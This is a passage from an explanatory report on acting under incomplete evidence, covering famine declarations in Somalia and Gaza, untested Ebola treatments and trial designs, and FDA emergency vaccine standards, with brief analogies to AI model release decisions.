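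Prompt relief could have prevented only some of those deaths, and only those can be attributed to waiting for the survey. If it would have prevented a third, the wait leads to 750 deaths. Waiting could be justified only if the survey's result might change what relief agencies do.

A finished survey also describes the past. Interviewers ask households who has died over a recall period, often about three months, and calculate the average death rate for that period. If the death rate doubles every four weeks and the recall period is 12 weeks, the average is only about 42% of the current rate. A survey that ended on the day the true rate reached 2 would give 0.84, below even the emergency threshold. The survey average would not reach 2 until five weeks later, when the true rate would be almost 4.8.

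Chance adds further doubt. Among 3,000 people followed over 12 weeks, a death rate of 2 per 10,000 a day produces about 50 deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 1.5 to 2.6, and accounting for the clustering of deaths in particular villages would widen it. So a well-run survey of that size could not firmly distinguish a famine from a Phase 4 emergency.

### Somalia, 2010 to 2012

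Monitors began warning of a food crisis in southern and central Somalia in late 2010, after the rains failed. Third World Resurgence, an advocacy magazine, says the famine was predicted almost a year in advance. Food prices then rose sharply, and aid organisations had limited access to the worst-hit areas. The UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011.

FEWS NET and FSNAU, the UN's food security unit for Somalia, later commissioned a study of how many people had died. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* reports that 133,000 of the dead were children under five. According to FSNAU, another 290,000 people would have died in the same area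 and period without the crisis.

About 4.6% of the population and 10% of children under five died. In Lower Shabelle, one of the worst-affected regions, about 18% of young children died. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* puts the peak at about 30,000 excess deaths a month between May and August 2011. If that rate was steady, nearly 80,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration on 20 July. That is almost a third of the total, and it excludes deaths from the preceding winter and spring.

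Deaths began to climb in late 2010, well before relief agencies mobilised. The deaths before July can't all be attributed to the delay, because the study did not evaluate the humanitarian response and earlier funding would not have removed the restrictions on access. Still, the study undercuts the idea that governments were waiting for information. They had forecasts for most of a year, and by the time the declaration confirmed the disaster, it was already near its peak.

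### Gaza, 2025

Evidence was harder for the committee to get in Gaza. Israel imposed an almost total blockade on aid from early March to mid-May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile* (2026). Aid organisations had planned a representative household survey during the ceasefire early that year, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. On 22 August the committee concluded, with reasonable evidence, that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine. It had reviewed Gaza four times before without finding famine.

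Israel rejected the finding. The table compares the evidence in the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) with the main objections in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza.

| Criterion | Committee's evidence | Israel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme lack of food: 20% | 36% of respondents in a remote survey reported very severe hunger | Another July survey gave 12% |
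| Acute malnutrition: 30% by weight and height | More than 15% by arm circumference, doubling about every four weeks | The full July data gave 12.2%, and the arm cut-off should be about 23% |
| Deaths: 2 per 10,000 a day | No direct measurement, so the committee inferred the rate | Famine would have killed 100 to 200 people a day in Gaza City, far more than anyone reported |

On food, the committee relied mainly on the survey with the higher figure, and Israel accused it of cherry-picking. The simple average of the two surveys is 24%, still above the threshold, but a threefold difference between them suggests that at least one was inaccurate. The committee itself recommended investigating why the hunger questions gave different results.

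### The dispute over arm circumference

Surveyors normally compare each child's weight with the norm for that height, and the 30% criterion is based on this method. In Gaza the only data were tape measurements of children's upper arms, taken by health workers at clinics, vaccination sessions and feeding programmes. Because the tape usually identifies fewer malnourished children, the IPC sets a lower cut-off of 15% for it. A result above 15% can mean either Phase 4 or famine, and analysts must choose between them using other evidence, including how the two measures relate locally.

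Nobody had measured how malnutrition rates by arm circumference relate to rates by weight and height in Gaza, so the committee used nine surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East. In those surveys, the median rate by weight and height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm circumference. Dividing the 30% famine threshold for weight and height by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the standard cut-off for arm circumference. Israel's analysts put the true ratio in the region at 1.3, which would raise the cut-off to 23%. With their ratio, a 15% rate by arm circumference corresponds to about 20% by weight and height, which is Phase 4, below famine.

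In December 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee defended its method in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses*. It acknowledged that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results. It also pointed out that it had used the 15% cut-off in Gaza since March 2024, and that four of its five reviews had not led to a famine finding. Alex de Waal, who directs the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that arm measurements were standard practice when fuller data were lacking. This answers the charge that the committee lowered its cut-off in August. But it doesn't establish that 15% was the right cut-off for Gaza, and a ratio taken from nine other populations is weak evidence that it was.

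The two sides also disagreed about whether malnutrition had passed 15%. Israel's figure of 12.2% is an average for all of July, but the committee had asked for data in half-month segments because conditions were changing quickly. If malnutrition doubled over four weeks and averaged 12.2%, it would have been about 17% at the end. The monthly average is therefore compatible with the committee's finding, provided that malnutrition was rising.

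Israel disputed that too. The tables annexed to the August report showed roughly the same malnutrition in both halves of July. The committee then explained that it had used a larger dataset, received on 12 August and not published with the report. Israel alleged that this dataset included poor-quality samples and shifted dates, "bordering on outright fraud". The committee wrote that the discrepancies made no significant difference to the results and arose because field staff update the database almost daily. Whoever is right, publishing a table that did not match the analysis made the finding much harder for outsiders to check.

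The sample of children was also disputed. Israel argued that the data would overstate malnutrition because clinics attract sick and hungry children. The committee accepted that this could happen but expected opposing biases to outweigh it. Many of the children measured were receiving supplementary food that others lacked, and the screenings often left out children already under treatment. Only a random survey could have shown which effect was larger.

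### Deaths that nobody counted

The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the case for declaring famine. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition, with a recent average of six a day. The IPC Famine Review Committee argued that this was a fraction of the real toll, because many people died at home and doctors often recorded an injury or illness as the cause when hunger had made it fatal. An earlier household study had found about twice as many deaths overall as the ministry reported.

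Correcting for a twofold undercount would raise six deaths a day only to twelve. Hunger deaths may have been undercounted by much more than deaths overall, but nobody measured this. The committee instead inferred the death rate from what usually follows widespread malnutrition, disease and the collapse of health care, as IPC rules allow. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that declaring a famine without evidence of mass death makes the word meaningless.

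The threshold itself is part of the difficulty. *Rethinking current famine classification*, a 2026 paper in *The Lancet*, criticises the use of one mortality threshold everywhere and puts Gaza's pre-war death rate at less than 0.1 per 10,000 people a day. Wageningen University & Research estimates that deaths in Gaza would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach 2 per 10,000, compared with six or sevenfold in rural Somalia. A local baseline would make the threshold more sensitive in Gaza, but "famine" would then describe very different death rates in different countries.

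The committee declined to classify North Gaza Governorate because it had too little evidence, even though it thought conditions there were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse. As a result, the people aid workers could least reach got no famine finding. A release rule that blocks an AI model only when there is evidence of danger has the same flaw, since the least-tested model has the least evidence against it.

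### What has happened since

The committee had projected that famine would spread to two more governorates by the end of September 2025, but it did not. Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October, more food came in, and in December the IPC moved Gaza Governorate down to Phase 4. *Rethinking current famine classification* calls this a retraction, but that same month the IPC Famine Review Committee reaffirmed that famine had existed from July to mid-August.

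In July 2026, the IPC placed all five of Gaza's governorates in Phase 3, "crisis", and found that acute malnutrition had fallen to acceptable levels. *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that about 1.2 million people, or 59% of the population, still faced acute hunger. The IPC expected that figure to exceed 1.4 million by December. COGAT called the assessment biased. Israel denies that it restricted food as a policy, though it has acknowledged a shortage in 2025.

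Gaza finally had its representative survey in June 2026. Researchers examined 1,335 children in areas home to about 83% of the population, according to UN figures in Greatreporter's *How Israel Turned a UNICEF Nutrition Survey Into a Weapon* (2026), an article strongly critical of Israel. The researchers found very little acute malnutrition. Zlochin (2026), in *How a United Nations study shatters the Gaza starvation narrative*, argued that the results undermined the main justification for the famine finding, and Reingold (2026), in *New UNICEF-Led Data Undermines Claims of Gaza Famine*, reported renewed debate over whether the finding had been correct. Lee, in the Australian Associated Press fact-check *No, UNICEF report does not contradict Gaza famine declaration*, rated the claim of a contradiction false because the survey took place nearly a year after the declaration.

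Lee is right that children's weight after eight months of ceasefire can't be used to work out how many were malnourished the previous July. The survey could still help with the argument about the cut-off, because surveys of this type normally record both arm circumference and weight for height, and so provide a ratio between the two from Gaza itself. But a ratio measured among mostly well-fed children may not hold during severe hunger.

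### Waiting for the declaration

Critics object that a famine threshold becomes a reason to wait until a population crosses it. World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* calls famine an arbitrary threshold and argues that the response is already failing by the time experts come close to warning of one. Dawn's *How global hunger monitor determines famine* (2025) notes that a famine classification can focus attention but triggers no formal response. Governments can therefore wait for a classification and still do little after it.

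The threshold can also encourage people to stop responding too soon. The committee described a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies worsened hunger, an IPC alert followed, and supplies rose enough to move malnutrition away from the famine line, then fell again months later. It feared that small improvements around the line would delay the larger response people needed.

The IPC replies that nobody is supposed to wait for Phase 5. It publishes the earlier phases, alerts and projections so that governments can act sooner. The IPC Famine Review Committee wrote that a projection should count as effective rather than inaccurate if it prompts action that prevents the famine.

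This is a fair account of how the system should work, but Somalia had the early warnings and received little help. The defence of projections also makes them hard to test, because a forecast of famine that doesn't come true may have prompted the help that prevented it. Testing a forecast therefore requires checking whether anyone acted differently because of the warning. In Gaza, supplies began to rise in early August, soon after an IPC alert on 29 July, which is consistent with the committee's account but does not prove that the alert caused the increase. A developer that withholds an AI model has the same trouble showing that it prevented any harm.

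The committee has rejected some warnings of famine. In May 2024 it reviewed a FEWS NET analysis of northern Gaza and did not find it plausible given the uncertainty, according to the World Peace Foundation (2024). This is some evidence against the charge that the committee was determined to find famine regardless of the data.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Relief agencies have tried to rely less on full surveys when making decisions. *The Good Enough Guide* (2007), a handbook from a group of aid agencies called the Emergency Capacity Building Project, advises field staff to choose simple ways of measuring results over elaborate ones. Talking to a few aid recipients this week may be more useful than a full study after the programme ends. The guide does not treat "good enough" as second best, but it advises staff to revise a quick method when conditions allow.

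That advice suits decisions that staff can correct. An agency that sends too much food to one village can send the next truck elsewhere. The advice applies only partly to AI releases, because acting on thin evidence is usually cautious in famine relief but risky when releasing a model. A developer can widen or narrow access to a model that runs on its own computers, but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

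Anticipatory action goes further by moving the decision to before the disaster. Donors, agencies and governments agree on which forecast will trigger a payment, how large the payment will be, and what it is for. When that forecast arrives, nobody has to negotiate over whether the situation is bad enough to justify paying.

Some forecasts will be wrong. Suppose early aid costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of losses if the disaster came. Acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster exceeds one in three, so up to two false alarms for every real disaster would be acceptable. More might be acceptable, since cash that reaches poor families before a flood that never comes still does them some good.

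A UN scheme in Bangladesh used this approach in July 2020, when forecasters predicted severe flooding on the Jamuna River. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of 23,434 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that had received nothing. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better and had lost fewer of their possessions. The programme had not chosen recipients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

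The scheme put agencies on standby when the forecast probability of a severe flood passed 50%, and a later forecast, about five days ahead, started the payments. If the forecasts were well calibrated, up to half of the standbys would be false alarms. The 2020 flood did come, so the scheme had no false alarms in one activation. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, that result excludes only false-alarm rates above 95%. To get a useful estimate, the agencies would have to run the trigger against many years of past forecasts and count how often it would have paid out when no flood followed.

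## Ebola: giving untested treatments in an epidemic

Ebola is a viral disease that often kills around half of the people it infects. In 2014 an outbreak in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone became the largest Ebola outbreak in history. Doctors had no drug or vaccine known to work in people, but they had a few that had worked in animals. A panel advising the World Health Organization (WHO) judged that doctors could offer these to patients, provided they also collected evidence on whether the drugs worked. Doctors, regulators and ethicists then disagreed over what kind of evidence to collect, and most trials started too late to give an answer.

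### The WHO panel of August 2014

Early in the epidemic, treatment centres could offer patients little more than a bed, meals, fluids and painkillers. WHO and some aid organisations at first opposed using untested drugs, partly because of rumours that foreign health workers were spreading the disease. Opinion changed in July 2014, when two infected American aid workers, Kent Brantly and Nancy Writebol, received ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that had protected monkeys but had never been given to humans. Both recovered. According to the National Academies' *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), Liberians then asked why Americans had a cure when officials said that none existed.

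The recoveries were weak evidence that ZMapp worked. Both patients also had advanced care at an American hospital, and their lead doctor, Bruce Ribner, did not know whether the drug had helped, made no difference or slowed their recovery.

On 11 August, WHO put the question to 12 advisers in a three-hour conference call. As WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014) records, they agreed unanimously that doctors could offer untested drugs and vaccines under certain conditions:

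- the product had proved safe and effective in animals, particularly in monkeys and other primates;
- patients, or their families if they were too ill, chose freely after hearing how little anyone knew about the product;
- doctors could also provide ordinary supportive care and manage side effects;
- doctors collected data on the results and shared them quickly, even when they gave the product outside a trial;
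- countries and patients received the scarce doses fairly, under openly stated rules;
- the effort did not delay proper trials or draw resources from infection control.

The panel could not agree on who should get treatment first. Many members favoured health workers, who risk their lives and help control the outbreak, but others wanted ordinary patients to have the same priority. Critics objected that the panel had no member from the three affected countries. Each patient could refuse a drug, but the communities most patients would come from had no vote on the conditions for its use.

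WHO later developed these conditions into a framework for the period before a trial can begin, called monitored emergency use of unregistered interventions (MEURI). Doctors may give an unproven drug if no proven treatment exists, an ethics committee approves, the patient consents, and the doctors monitor and share the results. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* describes doctors using four drugs this way early in a 2018 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, before a trial of the same four began. MEURI can reveal severe side effects, but it can't reveal a moderate benefit because it has no comparison group.

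### Risk measured against the disease

The panel asked for the best available assessment of a drug's risks and benefits, and set no maximum for the risk. For a patient with Ebola, this meant comparing the drug with a disease that was already likely to be fatal. Suppose 60% of patients die without a drug, and doctors think the drug would either cut this to 45% or raise it to 65%. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, so giving the drug is worthwhile if the chance that it helps is above one in four.

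The same reasoning sets a much stricter safety standard for treating healthy people. If someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching Ebola and half of those infected die, even a perfect vaccine prevents only 5 deaths per 10,000 people. A vaccine that killed 1 in 1,000 would cause 10 deaths per 10,000, twice as many as it could prevent. Regulators therefore want far more evidence of safety before they authorise a vaccine for the general public in an emergency.

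Ebola patients had something to lose from untested drugs, because about half would have survived without them and a harmful drug could kill them. The National Academies point out that most drugs at such an early stage turn out to be ineffective or even harmful. The death rate also depended on the quality of care. Of 27 patients treated in American and European hospitals, only 5 died. Many of them received experimental drugs, and they may have differed from West African patients in other ways, so the gap in death rates isn't all due to better care. But to the extent that better care did save lives, untested drugs looked acceptable partly because West African treatment centres lacked fluids, equipment and staff.

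An Ebola patient offered an untested drug can refuse it and bears most of the risk if they take it, unlike the victims of a weapon that someone built with an AI model's help. Most of those victims also weren't already facing a high chance of death that the model might reduce.

### The dispute over randomised trials

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients at random to receive either the new drug or ordinary care alone. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large enough difference in deaths is probably due to the drug. The main dispute of autumn 2014 was whether doctors should run such trials with Ebola patients.

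Adebamowo, Bah-Sow, Binka and colleagues (2014) argued in *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola* against insisting on randomisation. The 17 signatories included the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, the Oxford epidemiologist Peter Horby, and Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a leading Congolese Ebola researcher. Randomisation is usually ethical when doctors are unsure which treatment is better, but the signatories thought it might not be when ordinary care left patients with up to a 70% chance of death and the drug offered at least some hope. The Western health workers who received ZMapp were not randomised, and the signatories wrote that they would not agree to be randomised themselves. They also feared that frightened people would avoid treatment centres that might deny them a drug, which would spread the disease further.

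They proposed giving different drugs at different sites and comparing deaths with earlier records. Doctors would immediately adopt any drug with a very large benefit, drop those with no effect, and run randomised trials only on the promising ones in between. They also accepted randomising patients between two experimental drugs, because no patient would then receive ordinary care alone.

Cox, Borio and Temple (2014), all of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued in *Evaluating Ebola Therapies* that randomisation was the most efficient and reliable way to find out whether a drug worked, because death rates from Ebola varied widely and some patients received better care than others. Clifford Lane of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases objected that opponents of randomisation were assuming the drugs worked, had no side effects and affected every patient alike.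 The bioethicists Annette Rid and Ezekiel Emanuel warned that giving drugs outside trials would use up scarce resources and undermine the collection of reliable data.

The objection that a trial withholds a cure is weaker when the drug is scarce. If there are 100 doses and 200 patients, 100 people will go without the drug no matter what the doctors do, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who they are. It also creates a comparison group without reducing the number of people treated. This argument fails once there is enough of the drug for everybody.

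Much of the disagreement was about how large a benefit to look for. Doctors wouldn't need a comparison group to notice a drug that cut the death rate from 70% to 10%, but they could easily mistake a drop from 37% to 22% for the effect of better nursing or healthier patients. People who expected the epidemic to keep growing had more reason to look only for a dramatic cure. One official American projection was over a million cases within months, though the actual total was about 28,000.

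### What the uncontrolled trials left behind

Researchers ran several trials without randomised comparison groups. One, in Sierra Leone, tested TKM-130803, a drug that had protected monkeys. They stopped the trial after 11 of the first 14 patients died, because they had defined a survival rate of 50% or less as not promising. But they had no records of how much virus earlier patients had carried, which strongly affects survival. Some reports suggest that only about 10% of patients with high levels survived. If all 14 patients had high levels, one or two would have been expected to survive without the drug, and three survived with it. The drug may therefore have harmed the patients, done nothing, or helped slightly.

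A trial of plasma from Ebola survivors had a similar problem. It found no significant improvement over earlier patients, but the National Academies note that it could not have detected a moderate benefit, so its result might lead doctors to abandon a useful treatment.

The opposite error may have happened with favipiravir, an influenza drug that 126 patients received in Guinea. The researchers released encouraging interim results in February 2015, and the government expanded use of the drug. The final results were inconclusive, yet in 2016 Guinea made favipiravir part of standard treatment. The panel had wanted doctors to stop using treatments that didn't work, but an inconclusive trial gives them no clear reason to stop.

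### The ZMapp trial and its preset bar

The only randomised trial of a treatment during the epidemic tested ZMapp. Researchers planned to enrol 200 patients and give half of them ZMapp in addition to standard care. They would then use the deaths in each group to calculate the probability that ZMapp was better than standard care alone (the posterior probability). They decided in advance to declare the drug effective only if this probability reached 97.5%.

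The ZMapp trial began in March 2015, when the epidemic was already waning, and enrolled only 72 patients, or 0.25% of everyone who caught Ebola in the outbreak, according to *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*. *A randomized, controlled trial of ZMapp for ebola virus infection* (PREVAIL II Writing Group, 2016) reported that 13 of 35 patients (37%) died with standard care alone and 8 of 36 (22%) died with ZMapp. The posterior probability that ZMapp was better than standard care alone was 91.2%, which was below the trial's threshold.

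The 91.2% figure means that the odds were about ten to one that ZMapp reduced deaths by any amount, not that it worked in 91.2% of patients. Plausible effects ranged from 36 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 7 more.

A high bar limits how often a useless drug passes by luck. With a bar of 97.5%, about 1 useless drug in 40 would pass, and with a bar of 90%, about 1 in 10. This matters when there are many weak candidates. WHO received proposals every day during the epidemic, including silver nanoparticles and fluid from vultures' stomachs. A WHO committee eventually listed about 20 possible drugs, many of which had already shown no activity against the virus. If all 20 were useless and researchers tested each against a bar of 90%, about two would pass.

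ZMapp fell short of the threshold mainly because the trial was small. With the same death rates among 200 patients, the posterior probability would have been about 99%. The actual trial's conclusion is not secure, because three fewer deaths in the ZMapp group would have been enough to meet the threshold, and three more would have lowered the probability to about 70%.

CIDRAP's *Trial offers mixed view of Ebola drug ZMapp* reports that of the eight patients who died on ZMapp, seven died before the second of their three infusions. The drug might have done better if these patients had received it earlier. But to exclude their deaths fairly, researchers would also have to exclude early deaths in the other group, and they would be changing the test after seeing the result.

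A doctor treating a single patient does not need a 97.5% chance of benefit. By the break-even formula, a 91.2% chance justifies treatment unless the harm from being wrong is more than ten times the benefit from being right. In *Ebola Drug ZMapp Could Be Effective in Treatment*, trial statistician James Neaton told the University of Minnesota School of Public Health that the data were sufficient to recommend ZMapp for emergency use in a future epidemic. *Safeguarding against Ebola* describes the drug as widely considered part of standard care.

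ZMapp became a default treatment even though it had failed the test for proof of efficacy. That was defensible while no better drug existed, but relying on ZMapp also made it important to keep testing it against newer drugs.

### The PALM trial in Congo

That test came during the outbreak that began in Congo in 2018. Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues describe the PALM trial in *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*. The trial randomly assigned 681 patients to ZMapp, the antiviral drug remdesivir, or one of two newer antibody treatments, mAb114 and REGN-EB3. All patients also received standard care.

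| Trial | Treatment added to standard care | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2015 | None | 37% |
| West Africa, 2015 | ZMapp | 22% |
| Congo, 2018–19 | ZMapp | 50% |
| Congo, 2018–19 | Remdesivir | 53% |
| Congo, 2018–19 | mAb114 | 35% |
| Congo, 2018–19 | REGN-EB3 | 34% |

An independent board reviewed the results during the trial. On 9 August 2019 the study leaders stopped it early on the board's advice, after data from 499 patients favoured the two newer antibodies, according to ENN's *Investigational drugs reduce risk of death from Ebola virus disease*. The FDA approved both in late 2020.

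The table also shows how comparing patients with earlier ones can mislead. The death rate with mAb114 was almost the same as with standard care alone in West Africa, so comparing those two groups would have suggested that mAb114 did almost nothing. Its benefit was clear only in comparison with the Congolese patients who received ZMapp at the same time. The death rate with ZMapp was more than twice as high in Congo as in West Africa. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease* reports that patients in the two trials had similar levels of virus on average, although those in Congo had been ill for about a day longer.

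PALM shows that doctors who kept giving ZMapp to everyone would have lost patients whom a newer antibody could have saved. It does not prove that ZMapp was useless, because the trial had no group on standard care alone.

Nearly 60 more patients in the trial might have survived if those who received ZMapp or remdesivir had received one of the better antibodies instead. The doctors did not know beforehand which drugs were better, and stopping the trial early kept that number from growing.

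PALM largely settled the argument of 2014 by giving each side what it most wanted. The trial gave every patient an experimental drug, as Adebamowo and colleagues had suggested, and assigned the drugs at random, as the regulators had wanted. Muyembe, who had signed the letter against insisting on randomised trials, and Lane, who had defended such trials, both co-authored PALM.

### Vaccinating in rings

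Researchers testing the rVSV-ZEBOV vaccine in Guinea in 2015 found another way to combine action with learning. Whenever doctors confirmed a new case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a group called a ring. The researchers randomly assigned each ring to have its eligible adults vaccinated either immediately or 21 days later.

According to *The ring vaccination trial*, the researchers rejected a placebo because officials in Guinea and abroad did not want to leave vulnerable people unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available. Delaying vaccination in some rings still gave the researchers a comparison group for three weeks, about the longest Ebola takes to cause symptoms after infection, but some people in those rings fell ill while they waited.

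The design also suited a fading epidemic, since the researchers went wherever a new case appeared. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* compares the Guinea trial with two other large vaccine trials in West Africa, which found too few cases to measure efficacy. Nobody vaccinated in the Guinea trial developed Ebola 10 days or more after their ring was randomised, while cases occurred in the comparison groups. The researchers reported an efficacy of 100%, though the interim results were consistent with any efficacy above about 75%.

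The researchers published those interim results in July 2015 and then offered immediate vaccination to every new ring. The vaccine is now called Ervebo.

An AI developer could use this design in a staged release by choosing at random which customers receive a new model first, then comparing their rate of misuse with that of the other customers for a few weeks. The comparison would work for common harms that the developer can trace to a particular customer, such as fraud, but not for rare attacks.

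### Trials prepared before the outbreak

Nearly everyone involved in 2014 later agreed that they had spent too long debating trial designs. Uganda had the same problem in 2022, when an outbreak of the Sudan species of Ebola ended before researchers could test a candidate vaccine, as Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak* recounts. But the researchers had written a protocol and trained the teams, and doses were later placed in the country. When Uganda confirmed another outbreak on 30 January 2025, they prepared a randomised ring trial in four days, according to Zawya's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda*.

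Even a trial that starts this fast can fail to show whether the vaccine works. Uganda had three confirmed cases when vaccination began, and researchers in a ring trial learn only from rings in which people are at risk of falling ill. If an outbreak ends quickly, they can pause the trial and resume it in the next outbreak.

Congo's 2026 outbreak shows what happens when the preparation is missing or slower. Officials declared it in May. No proven vaccine or specific treatment existed for its cause, the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the one in West Africa. The first vaccine trial, Tumaini, began only in late October. By then there had been more than 9,700 cases and 4,600 deaths, according to WAM's *WHO announces launch of first Ebola vaccine clinical trial in DR Congo* (2026).

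The Tumaini trial uses ring vaccination to test whether Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo, and researchers can add other vaccines to it. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reports that Meg Doherty, WHO's director of science for health, expected results to take several months. On 30 November, volunteers received an Oxford vaccine, the first designed for the virus. Another trial is testing whether the antiviral pill obeldesivir prevents illness after exposure. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported more than 12,000 infections and 6,000 deaths by 1 December.

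Health officials could have given Ervebo to contacts in May without a trial, since it had a good safety record and laboratory and animal tests suggested some protection. This would have saved lives if the vaccine works, but might have given people false confidence while the virus spread if it doesn't. A ring trial in May would have vaccinated some contacts immediately and could have shown months earlier whether the vaccine works. Violence in eastern Congo would have made a trial difficult, but Ervebo, unlike the Oxford vaccine, was already approved when the outbreak began.

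## Vaccines authorised or withdrawn before the evidence was complete

Vaccines go mostly to healthy people, so a regulator that authorises one too early may injure people who would never have caught the disease. If it waits, people the vaccine would have protected fall ill. Regulators faced this choice with a rotavirus vaccine in 1999, and with COVID-19 and polio vaccines from 2020. All three programmes had to watch for harms too rare to show up in an ordinary trial, so much of the evidence came from people who had already received the vaccine.

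### The legal test in an emergency

American law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The agency must also find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Licensure, the ordinary form of approval, is harder to get because the manufacturer must demonstrate that the vaccine is safe, pure and potent, according to the FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020).

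The emergency test requires neither a minimum benefit nor a completed trial. The FDA applied this test on 28 March 2020, when it authorised hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The drugs had blocked the virus in laboratory cultures, and some doctors had reported encouraging results in small groups of patients. President Donald Trump had publicly promoted hydroxychloroquine.

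The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June after concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work against COVID-19 and could cause dangerous heart rhythms. Ten days earlier, researchers running RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In their final results, 27% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those on usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

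The FDA had therefore been too permissive, although the drug arguably met the legal test in March, when it still seemed possible that it worked. The mistake lasted 11 weeks, but doctors might have gone on prescribing the drug for much longer if British doctors had not kept enrolling patients in a randomised trial.

### A stricter bar for vaccines

On 30 June 2020, two weeks after revoking that authorization, the FDA announced how effective a COVID-19 vaccine would have to be for licensure. In October it applied the same figures to emergency authorization and added others. It expected:

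- an estimated efficacy of at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%;
- a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose;
- well over 3,000 vaccine recipients followed for at least one month after the final dose;
- enough severe cases of COVID-19 to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse, which would generally mean five or more in the placebo group.

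These were formally recommendations, but the FDA warned that it did not expect to authorise a vaccine without the safety data. It wanted "clear and compelling" evidence because millions of healthy people would receive the vaccine within months. The agency could ask for this because the law did not specify how much evidence was needed to show that benefits outweigh risks. The FDA did not extend the recommendations to treatments, for which the balance of benefits and risks could be very different.

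Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk of disease. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 50 in a vaccine group of the same size, efficacy is 50%. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, admitted that the agency's 50% minimum was not based on a calculation. *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) reports his view that a much lower bar might let through vaccines with very little effect, while a bar of 70% or 80% might mean having no vaccine until most people had already been infected. He also said that eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine about 70% effective, given to at least 70% of the population. The FDA's bar was therefore the lowest efficacy it would accept, and less than it hoped for. Heidt, in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, found that vaccine experts disagreed over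 whether the bar was too low or too demanding.

The 30% limit guards against lucky results in small trials. Suppose 10 people fall ill in the vaccine group and 20 in the placebo group. The estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval extends below zero, so the vaccine might do nothing. With the same estimate, a trial would need about 150 cases to raise the lower bound above 30%. A more effective vaccine could pass with far fewer. The FDA thus specified how much benefit it required and how sure it had to be, both of which the emergency law had left open.

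### What two months could detect

The two-month figure had a stronger scientific basis. Krause and Gruber (2020), senior officials in the FDA's vaccine office, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly linked to vaccination generally start within six weeks, and that two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. Marks gave examples, including inflammation of the spinal cord and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

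Two months of follow-up also provided early evidence of whether protection lasts. The earliest antibodies peak within about two to four weeks, so a vaccine might appear highly effective for a month before its protection fades. Krause and Gruber called a median of two months the shortest follow-up that could give some confidence that protection was more than very short-lived.

Krause and Gruber acknowledged that two months of safety follow-up was much less than usual. For licensure, the FDA generally wants at least six months. Researchers had followed participants in trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix for a median of more than three years, and WHO had proposed three months for its own emergency procedure. Some of the COVID-19 vaccines also used technology that no licensed vaccine had used before, which was an argument for waiting longer. In support of the shorter period, Krause and Gruber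 cited the long record of when side effects appear, the severity of the pandemic and the large benefit a vaccine would have to show. Marks said of the two-month figure, "It's not perfect" (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

Longer follow-up reveals late side effects, but finding rare ones takes more participants. If none of 3,000 recipients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Following the same people for two years would hardly lower that limit if the side effect always appears within weeks. A developer testing an AI model has a similar choice between longer testing and more testers. Longer testing by the same few experts may find problems that take time to emerge, but it will reveal little about what a million different users might do.

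### How the Pfizer vaccine measured up

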